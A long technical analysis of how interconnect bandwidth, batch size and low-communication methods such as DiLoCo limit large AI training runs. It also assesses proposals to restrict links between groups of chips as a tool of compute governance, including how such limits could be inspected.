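The assumption about batch size affects the limit most. With 100 times the compute, the batch grows 2.2-fold in Epoch AI's baseline, 3.0-fold by Zhang and colleagues' formula and 4.6-fold by DeepSeek's. These modest differences change the limit by a factor of more than 100,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's formula rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek derived it largely from small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

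Better hardware would raise the limit less, unless bandwidth and delay improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better links would raise it at most a hundredfold, although it rises more than a thousandfold in their own simulation where both improve. They say improving both may be unrealistic. According to Epoch AI, delay has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017.

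Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers. In the simpler formula, halving the number of layers while keeping the same number of parameters raises the limit fourfold. It is unclear how much worse such a model would perform. Epoch AI inferred its rule for depth from models trained by Hoffmann and colleagues, who never tested whether those depths were the best choice.

### How close the runs of 2026 come

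OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company pretrained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

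Astra is therefore about 21 times smaller than the H100 limit, but the estimate is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges extend 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold in each direction, depending on the evidence. Only the 31-fold range would take Astra past the limit. The estimates also include training stages after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, groups of chips generate text separately, so that part of the total puts less strain on the links.

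Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run will reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in the second half of 2028. In a 2024 article, Epoch AI expected runs to reach that size in around three years, by late 2027. But the article put the largest run at the time at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and growth at four- to fivefold a year, which would take about four years.

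Enough computing power may exist before then. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so three months at Fairwater would provide between 0.7 and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Lee's measure adds up separate runs, which don't exchange data with one another, so a single run of that size would put far more load on the network.

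Money could become a limit before bandwidth does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A run at the H100 limit would cost a fiftieth of that, still more than $20 billion. Epoch AI nevertheless forecast in 2024 that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, after considering delay, power, chip production and data. A three-month run of that size on H100 servers would be possible but inefficient.

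### Utilisation in published runs

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 shows, on a small scale, the effect of a fixed batch. According to Meta's paper, utilisation was 43 percent on 8,192 H100s and 41 percent on 16,384, both with 16 million tokens per batch. Meta attributed the drop to each group of chips receiving a smaller share of the batch. Doubling the number of chips still made training about 1.9 times as fast. The 38 percent at the bottom of Meta's range came from a later stage with much longer texts.

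In newer results, utilisation doesn't steadily decline as training runs get larger. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 took about the same training compute, yet V3's utilisation was almost twice as high. At this scale, model design and software affect utilisation much more than the size of the run does. Nvidia's test on 12,288 chips can't show such a decline because it didn't divide a fixed batch across the chips.

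Astra's estimated training compute is not reliable evidence of its utilisation, because Epoch AI has to assume a utilisation when it estimates compute from the number of chips and the training time.

Developers have also trained models across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. Google split each copy of the model among chips within one pod, its term for a tightly connected cluster, and used data parallelism between pods, including those at different sites. A delay of a few milliseconds between sites matters little if they exchange gradients once per step and each step lasts several seconds. Providing enough bandwidth between sites is harder, which is one reason to develop methods that exchange updates rarely.

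### Where the model may be wrong

Developers already use larger batches than Epoch AI's baseline assumes. For a run of Llama 3.1's size, the baseline gives a batch of about 9 million tokens, but Meta used 16 million. For V3, it gives about 27 million even after adjusting for the model's experts, but DeepSeek used 63 million. Because the limit grows with the square of the batch size, differences like these would raise it three- to sixfold if they persisted in larger runs.

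Other assumptions make the limit look too high. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Apertus used more than 200, which produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. With ten times as many tokens per parameter and the same batch and depth, the absolute limit falls tenfold, because the run needs more steps for the same total arithmetic.

The simulation also leaves out breakdowns. At the per-chip failure rate of Reflection's Beam run, a cluster of 3.2 million chips would have a failure about every 35 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider failures at that scale difficult but probably manageable, and faster links alone wouldn't prevent them.

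The H100 limit assumes that traffic between eight-chip servers uses the slower network, but Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips by NVLink. For GB300 racks at full network speed, the paper's formula gives a bandwidth limit of about 5 × 10³⁰ operations. Delay would reduce efficiency sooner, at about 3 × 10³⁰. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that larger groups of closely connected chips have postponed the problem by several years.

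### What half the link speed would do

In the paper's formula, the largest run that bandwidth allows at good utilisation depends on three properties of the chip:

largest efficient run ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (computing performance)⁴

This relationship holds as long as the model's parameters stay in the chips' main memory, as they do in the examples below.

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run (operations) | Chips for a run of 10²⁷, at 40 percent utilisation |
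|---|---|---|
| As built | 2 × 10²⁸ | 320,000 |
| Half the network bandwidth | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| Half the memory bandwidth | 5 × 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| Half the computing performance | 3 × 10²⁹ | 630,000 |

Halving the network bandwidth makes the largest efficient run 16 times smaller but has little effect on runs below that size. Halving each chip's computing performance doubles the number of chips every run needs, but the slower chips can work together efficiently on much larger runs. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they reach a limit 16 times lower about 1.7 years earlier.

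Above the limit, making up for slow links takes more chips than making up for slow arithmetic does below it. If utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, a developer with half the bandwidth needs 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips to restore the original speed. Below the limit, a developer whose chips compute half as fast needs twice as many.

The H800 wouldn't have had this effect, because Nvidia slowed only NVLink. By the same formula, its NVLink would still keep up with the arithmetic inside each server at the H100 limit. A rule meant to restrict very large runs would have to cover the network between servers too. On GB300 racks, even halving that network's bandwidth would leave the limit at about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, about 350 times the size of Astra.

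Chinese developers are probably further from these limits than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A shortage of chips would limit a developer there long before a network half as fast as the H100's did.

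## Training with little communication between chips

In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of a model exchange gradients in every step. In low-communication training, groups of chips train separately and exchange updates only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. If groups can train well this way, slow links between them matter much less, and rules that limit those links have much less effect.

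### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide the chips into groups. Each group has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. Every group starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each group trains its copy for several hundred steps with an ordinary optimiser, a version of Adam, and sends nothing to the other groups.
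3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared parameters, which all groups then copy.

With *M* groups, the calculation in steps 3 and 4 is

average difference = sum over all groups of (shared parameters − group's parameters) ÷ *M*

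Subtracting this average from the shared model would give the mean of the groups' models. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds part of the changes from earlier cycles, a technique called momentum. In the 2023 tests, using momentum worked better than plain averaging.

DiLoCo doesn't produce the same model as ordinary training, because the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges and each group calculates its gradients from slightly different parameters. Only experiments can show whether the resulting model is as good.

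### How much traffic it saves

Suppose two groups train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each sends two bytes per parameter, or 200 GB, per exchange. Suppose also that a step takes 4.9 seconds, as *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) assumes for a model of this size.

| | Exchange every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers |
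|---|---|---|---|
| Data each group sends per exchange | 200 GB | 200 GB | 50 GB |
| Time between exchanges | 4.9 s | 41 min | 41 min |
| Average speed, one direction | 327 Gbit/s | 0.65 Gbit/s | 0.16 Gbit/s |
| Data each group sends in 100,000 steps | 20,000 TB | 40 TB | 10 TB |

A data-centre network can easily carry 327 gigabits per second between two large groups, since the usual adapter for a single H100 handles 400. Providing that speed over long distances is expensive. Household connections are too slow even for the speeds in the last column, as they typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

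The average speeds are enough only if the groups send data all the time. In the original DiLoCo, the groups stop training while they exchange data. At 0.65 gigabits per second, the exchange would take as long as the 500 training steps, so the chips would be idle half the time. Reducing the idle time to 5 percent would require a connection 19 times as fast.

Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version, avoids most of this waiting. The groups exchange a few layers at a time, continue training while the data is in transit, and send 4-bit numbers. In a simulation of the 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo with exchanges every 100 steps needed a connection of only 1.1 gigabits per second to keep chips calculating 95 percent of the time, compared with 391 gigabits per second for ordinary training.

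Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth because the groups must exchange all the experts. Douillard and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 would need about 4 gigabits per second with Streaming DiLoCo and a terabit per second with ordinary training.

### What happens to quality

The main 2023 experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips that communicated every 500 steps. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. The times in the table exclude communication.

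| Method | Arithmetic | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary data parallelism did with the same amount of computation in the same time. Taking more steps one after another would produce an even better model with the same computation, but training would take eight times as long. Exchanging less often also made the model worse, with perplexity 2.9 percent higher when exchanges came every 1,000 steps than when they came every 50.

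The largest model in those tests had 400 million parameters. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two groups that exchanged updates every 100 steps. Its loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, although the groups exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. With four groups, the loss was slightly worse, at 2.47.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied how DiLoCo's results depend on the size of the model and the number of groups. They tried many settings on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. Groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, so a positive figure means DiLoCo did worse.

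| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo also beat ordinary training when run with a single group, which has no other group to exchange updates with. The outer optimiser therefore improves training by itself, and some of DiLoCo's good results come from that rather than from the groups training well separately.

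The penalty for using several groups shrinks as the model grows up to 2.4 billion parameters, but it's less clear that this continues in larger models. According to the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models, four groups should do better than ordinary training from roughly 4 billion parameters, but they still did worse at 10 billion.

Small differences in loss are expensive to make up. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one group to eight costs as much quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives somewhat higher figures:

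loss ∝ parameters^−0.0985 × groups^0.0116

To keep the loss constant, the model's size must grow as the number of groups to the power 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985, or 0.12. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, and so as the number of groups to the power 0.24. Eight groups therefore need 1.6 times the compute of one group, and 10,000 groups need about 9 times. The figure for 10,000 groups is a guess, since the formula is based on tests with at most eight.

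DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which could ease the batch-size limit on very large runs. The fitted formulas predict that the best batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is 4.6 times as large with four groups as with ordinary training.

### Runs over the internet

Several companies have used these methods to train models on servers in different places, joined by ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest such run and compare it with two earlier ones, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience.

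| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute, by the rule of six | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Participants at one time | up to 14 | not given | up to 20 |
| Chips per participant | 8 H100s | not given | 8 or more B200s |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 1 | 30 |
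| Calculating, then exchanging | 38 min, 8.3 min | not given | 20 min, 70 s |
| Share of time spent calculating | 82% | not given | 94.5% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |

Consilience did no better on MMLU than guessing, which gives 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored below the 41.7 percent of Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta trained on twice as many tokens.

Covenant-72B did much better. Two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Llama 2 70B and K2, scored 65.6 and 65.5 percent on the same test. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent, below Llama 2 70B at 84.3 and K2 at 82.9. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that training over the internet can produce a usable model of this size.

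Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, and at least 70 participants did at some point. A program checked updates by testing whether they improved the model. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. Each update is about 2 GB, including the positions of the chosen changes, compared with 288 GB if every change were sent as a 32-bit number.

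Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. If those limits apply to each of the eight chips in a participant's server, downloading 19 updates of 2 GB takes about 75 seconds, close to the reported time. If they apply to the whole server, the downloads take ten minutes, which is inconsistent with the reported time and would leave the chips idle for a third of the time. Even with the per-chip limits, a whole server needs only 4 gigabits per second, a hundredth of what a single H100's usual network adapter carries.

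The 94.5 percent is the share of time the chips spent calculating, not how much of their peak performance they reached. In each 20-minute round, a participant processed 11.8 million tokens. By the rule of six, each of its eight B200s performed about 530 trillion useful operations per second, between a fifth and a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak.

### Why each group still needs fast links

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between groups, but the chips inside a group still divide the model and exchange data at every step. The Covenant participants, for example, used fully sharded data parallelism among their own chips. The simulations also assume fast links inside each group. Douillard and colleagues consider only the bandwidth between data centres, and Charles and colleagues assume a 400-gigabit network within each one.

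A model's memory needs set the minimum group size. At ten bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's parameters and optimiser data fill 6.7 TB, so every group would need at least 36 chips with 190 GB each, before counting activations. The outer optimiser also takes up memory, so DiLoCo needs two thirds more for parameters and optimiser data than ordinary data parallelism. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in the servers' ordinary memory, which reduces the increase in chip memory to about 2 percent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

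Some researchers are also trying to divide a single copy of the model over slow connections. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes SPES, a method that gives different experts to different participants. SPES was used to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate 48 GB chips connected only by the internet. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research instead divided a model's layers among participants and compressed the activations up to 100-fold. That model had 8 billion parameters, less than one-eightieth as many as DeepSeek-V3. These methods could eventually remove the need for fast links inside a group, but so far they have worked only on small models.

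Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. To train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to generate text. The machines could use a version of the model a few steps out of date, so they didn't have to wait for each update.

### Slow and failed machines

In the original DiLoCo, all groups wait for the slowest one before they start the next cycle. Waiting wastes a lot of computing time in large runs, where something is often broken. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026).

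DiLoCo still works when some updates are lost. In the 2023 experiments, losing each group's update half the time raised perplexity by only 2.1 percent. Google developed this idea further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates as soon as a minimum number of groups are ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. Groups that are not ready continue training and join in later.

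To estimate the benefit of splitting chips into groups, Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. If they all train as a single group and the software can continue without the broken parts, 40 percent of the chips' time goes into useful training, compared with 86 percent for 16 groups. For 150,000 chips the gain is smaller, from 88 to 99 percent. Even developers with excellent links therefore have a reason to use DiLoCo, but only for runs with very many chips.

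### How far the approach can grow

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train one model across several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies lose little model quality because they need only a few large groups of chips. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

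Epoch AI thinks communities are limited more by the number of chips than by bandwidth. It estimates that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The lower figure is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The upper figure is based on Bitcoin, whose computers cost about $30 billion. Spending the same amount on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

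Epoch AI doesn't expect training runs over the internet to catch up with the largest ordinary runs this decade. In December 2025 it estimated the gap in compute at about 1,000-fold. Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 of the compute estimated for Astra, and it was small even among open projects. Judging by the plans in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), a model that Open Athena began training in August 2026 will need about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

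Since 2020, the training compute of internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used only eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, about the same as for the largest ordinary runs, so it would not close the gap.

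### Which link limits DiLoCo weakens

A limit on the network between servers is much less effective if the chips joined by fast scale-up links can hold a whole copy of the model. A CloudMatrix 384 has 49 TB of memory, enough for the parameters and optimiser data of a model with almost 5 trillion parameters. A developer could treat each system as a group and connect the systems with slow links, though using many systems would reduce the model's quality somewhat. An eight-chip H100 server has only 640 GB, enough for at most 64 billion parameters before counting activations. Training a larger model on such servers still requires a fast network to join several of them into a group.

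DiLoCo does little about a limit on scale-up links, such as the one that led to the H800, because the heaviest traffic on those links is within a group. Dividing the chips into smaller groups wouldn't be a good remedy either. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight groups takes 50 percent more compute to reach the same quality, whereas the H800's links lengthened a step in the eight-chip example by at most 27 percent.

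The methods do help a buyer whose chips are spread across several sites, none of which has enough for the whole run. Chips that could previously only train separate models can train one together. Epoch AI points out that this limits what governments can regulate if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

However, DiLoCo doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and can increase it because making up for any loss of quality takes more tokens or a larger model. If Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 also applied to DeepSeek-V3, training it in eight groups to the same quality would take 81 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips instead of 54. Finishing in 54 days would take about 1,000 more chips.

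## Proposals to limit the links between groups of chips

The 2022 rule capped the speed of a chip's links regardless of what they connected to. Later proposals would let chips communicate at full speed within a small group, but only very slowly with anything outside it. A company could still run trained models for its users, but it couldn't usefully combine thousands of chips in one training run.

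### Fixed sets

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to prevent buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train large models with worrying capabilities. The request appeared in the October 2023 document that dropped the old link limit.

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a limit they called a "fixed set". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that each chip could exchange data at high bandwidth with a group of chips authorised in advance, but only at restricted bandwidth with others. Ansari also describes a proposal linked to the Bureau's request, which would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 GB/s.

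*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents such limits as a more targeted alternative to withholding chips altogether, because owners could still use the chips for work that needs only a few at a time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that governments could export network-limited chips to countries they wouldn't send normal chips to. Neither paper specifies how slow the connection between groups should be.

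### A worked example with 128 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) imagines that the United States and China have agreed not to train models above a certain size, and that each wants to check on the other without seeing its code. It suggests that data centres divide their chips into groups of 128 and limit each group as a whole to sending and receiving 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s). A single H100's usual network adapter carries 400,000 times as much.

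The proposal relies on text being much smaller than gradients. Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1 405B running on H100s. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify one. From speeds that Meta measured on 16 chips, they estimate that a group of 128 can read 40,000 tokens of users' questions or write 8,000 tokens of answers per second. In training, each group must send and receive a full set of gradients, about 810 GB, for every 6.2-second step.

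| What crosses the group's boundary | Speed needed, one direction | Effect of a 125 KB/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | 85 KB/s | none |
| Answers | 17 KB/s | none |
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 GB/s | a 6.2-second step takes 75 days |
| Updates in low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | an exchange due every 10 minutes takes 18 hours |

A user would hardly notice the slow connection. If no other traffic is waiting, a question of 1,000 tokens crosses it in 17 milliseconds and an answer of 500 tokens in 9. Ordinary training would be about a million times slower, which rules it out.

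The claim that large training runs would take about 100 times as long comes from the last row. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer exchanges updates 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold, which reduces the traffic 10,000-fold. A run that normally takes three months would then take about 26 years.

They also check pipeline parallelism, which sends activations instead of gradients between groups. With the model's layers spread over 128 groups, the connection would carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other improvements raised that to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

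Scher and Thiergart call their limit an illustration, and the inference figures are its weakest part. At the 1,850 tokens per second per chip that DeepSeek reported for H800s, a group of 128 would generate 237,000 tokens per second and need about 500 KB/s, four times the limit. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would bring this down to about the limit, and Scher and Thiergart expect much stronger compression to be possible. Raising the limit fourfold instead would reduce the slowdown in training from about 100-fold to about 25-fold.

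### What low-communication training does to the 100-fold figure

The slowdown depends on how much developers can reduce the traffic between groups. The next table shows the slowdown in the same example for several reductions, assuming the groups calculate while they exchange data.

| Traffic reduced by a factor of | Basis | Training slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary data parallelism | 1,000,000 |
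| 400 | Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 2,600 |
| 2,200 | Covenant-72B, 2026, counting what each participant sends | 480 |
| 10,000 | Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 100 |
| 100,000 | a further tenfold improvement | 10 |

The allowance still exceeds what the largest internet run achieved, so it has held up for two years, but another tenfold improvement would remove most of the limit's effect. The loss of model quality from splitting training among groups offers some extra protection. By the formula fitted to DiLoCo's results, training in 128 groups takes about three times as much compute to match the quality of training in one, although no one has tested the formula with so many groups.

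The looser limit of 1 GB/s is less effective now than when it was proposed. If it applied to each chip separately, a group of 128 could send 128 GB/s, almost enough for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. If it applied to the whole group, it would slow ordinary training about 130-fold but wouldn't slow Streaming DiLoCo, which needs only a third of a gigabyte per second.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes from DeepMind's results that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect. Scher and Thiergart reply that regulators can tighten the limit as methods improve, and they doubt that training traffic will ever shrink to the size of text. Their reply is persuasive for a limit in networking equipment, which regulators can change, but a limit built into chips would be much harder to tighten once the chips are sold.

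### What one group can do by itself

Limiting the links between groups can't slow a training run by a factor greater than the number of groups, because a developer can always train on a single group. Meta's 16,384 chips would make 128 groups, each with enough memory for the whole model, so one group could do the run alone in 128 times the normal time. The 100-fold slowdown is therefore close to the most that any such limit could achieve for a cluster of that size.

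A single group needs less time to train a model as chips get faster. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 128 H800s would take 2.4 years to repeat V3's pretraining. If Nvidia's Rubin chips reached the same share of their 8-bit peak, 128 of them would take 98 days. To bring the time back to 2.4 years, regulators would have to reduce the group to about 14 chips.

Smaller groups make inference less efficient, and chipmakers are moving toward larger ones. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) estimates that today's largest groups with electrical scale-up links have about 72 to 144 chips, and predicts that optical links will allow more than 1,152. A group of 1,152 Rubin chips could repeat V3's pretraining in 11 days.

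Matching the leading models would take much longer. At the same speed, 128 Rubin chips would need 78 years to supply the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. A limit on links can therefore hold back the largest training runs of the time, but it can't stop developers from eventually matching older ones.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that limiting groups to even fewer chips could also prevent inference on very large models. Llama 3.1 405B, stored in 16-bit numbers, doesn't fit into the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. But increases in memory per chip weaken this use of the limit too, since four B300s have 1,152 GB.

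### When inference becomes part of training

The proposal assumes that regulators can allow inference while restricting training. However, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that generating training data could come to account for most of the computation in training, and that their limit wouldn't prevent groups from sharing this data, because it leaves each group as ordinary text. If updating the parameters took only 1 percent of the arithmetic, about 100 groups could contribute to one model even though only one of them updated its parameters.

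The limit would still make reinforcement learning awkward, because each updated copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to reach the groups that generate text. It would barely affect generating synthetic data from a finished model, which needs no such updates.

Ordinary users of a data centre would also have to wait 75 days each time they loaded a new model. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that lets each group of chips use a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise its use closely, because a connection that can load a model can also carry training updates.

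Images and video are also a problem because they contain far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest compressing them, allowing them only in groups under closer supervision, or restricting only the data that leaves a group, so that a model could receive images but answer in text. They admit that blocking image and video generation would be costly.

### How inspectors could check the links

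A limit in networking equipment is relatively easy to inspect. Scher and Thiergart propose random visits, security cameras and switches whose setting is visible from outside. Inspectors would never need to see the model, its code or its training data. They would have to know where the chips are, check that the equipment is what it appears to be, and rule out hidden connections, including radio. Scher and Thiergart think such a system could be ready in less than two years.

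Ansari broadly agrees, rating limits outside the chip as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Limits inside the chip get the lowest rating, "speculative". According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, limits outside the chip are quick to introduce but depend on continued access to each data centre, while limits inside the chip take years to develop but are more robust afterwards.

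Another option is to add a secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could encrypt the chip's traffic so that only approved partners could read it. Scher and Thiergart think a version of this could also be ready within two years. According to Ansari, published work has not examined how much such a processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

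Inspecting the links doesn't show whether the groups are working on parts of the same project. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could divide a large run into smaller tasks that each comply with the limit, and that inspectors might not notice without records connecting the tasks. It therefore recommends fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute.

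A country could also leave the agreement and quickly restore its fast links. Scher and Thiergart concede this but point out that the same flexibility lets governments relax the limit if large training runs become safe. They add that limits built into chips would also be hard to maintain through years of open resistance, during which a country could make unrestricted chips.

### Compared with a limit on total computing performance

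A regulator that wanted to slow large training runs 100-fold by limiting total computing performance would have to leave the owner of 16,384 H100s with only 164. The owner's capacity to answer users would also fall 100-fold. Under a limit on links, the owner would keep all 16,384 chips and could use most of their capacity to generate text. This is the main argument for limiting links, and it is strong wherever governments want to stop large training runs but not the use of AI.

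| | Limit on links between groups | Limit on total computing performance |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | text inference on any number of chips, and training within one group | any use of the permitted chips |
| What it burdens | images, video, loading models, and scientific work across many groups | every use, in proportion |
| What inspectors must check | every connection that leaves a group | how many chips there are and where |
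| What weakens it over time | faster chips, larger groups and methods that send less data | algorithms that need less compute |
| What makes it too strict over time | faster inference, which needs more bandwidth for text | faster chips, if the threshold stays fixed |

Such limits could considerably burden science. A 1-megabit connection would confine each weather model or similar simulation to one group of chips. Ansari finds no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation doesn't provide one because it considers only AI models.

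A limit on total computing is simpler to justify, because every training method requires arithmetic. But a fixed limit becomes outdated. A threshold on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve, and a threshold on computing performance applies to smaller clusters as chips improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for hard limits on AI computation, accepts that such limits could eventually apply to individual chips and overlap with consumer hardware.

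Regulators can reduce this problem by defining the limit relative to other countries. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed holding China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. Officials would reset the chip thresholds as both countries' hardware improved, using interconnect speed along with TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth. Such a limit would preserve an American lead, but it wouldn't cap the absolute size of China's training runs.

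Governments can also combine the two kinds of measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic) and 100 gigabits per second of networking. As under the 2022 chip rule, slow enough links could have avoided the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Proposals, bills and designs since 2025

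The idea of fixed sets has reached American policy debates but not export law. As possible conditions for export, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends selling chips in fixed sets, with "bandwidth bottlenecking" to prevent unauthorised training. Congress has shown more interest in where chips are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms such as regular location checks and software authentication. CSIS doesn't list limits on links between chips among these mechanisms.

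The hardware to enforce such limits doesn't exist yet. In April 2026 Ansari found that Nvidia's chips had fast links within a group but no mechanism to enforce a restriction on links outside it. Three months later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) described enforcement mechanisms in chips as still mostly policy proposals. It argues for controls that would slow a chip by degrees when necessary and otherwise let it run at full speed. These controls would limit the chip's performance instead of its links.

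*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that leading firms could develop the necessary security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work began now, chips with built-in link limits would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Limits in networking equipment could arrive several years earlier, but only in data centres whose owners let inspectors in.
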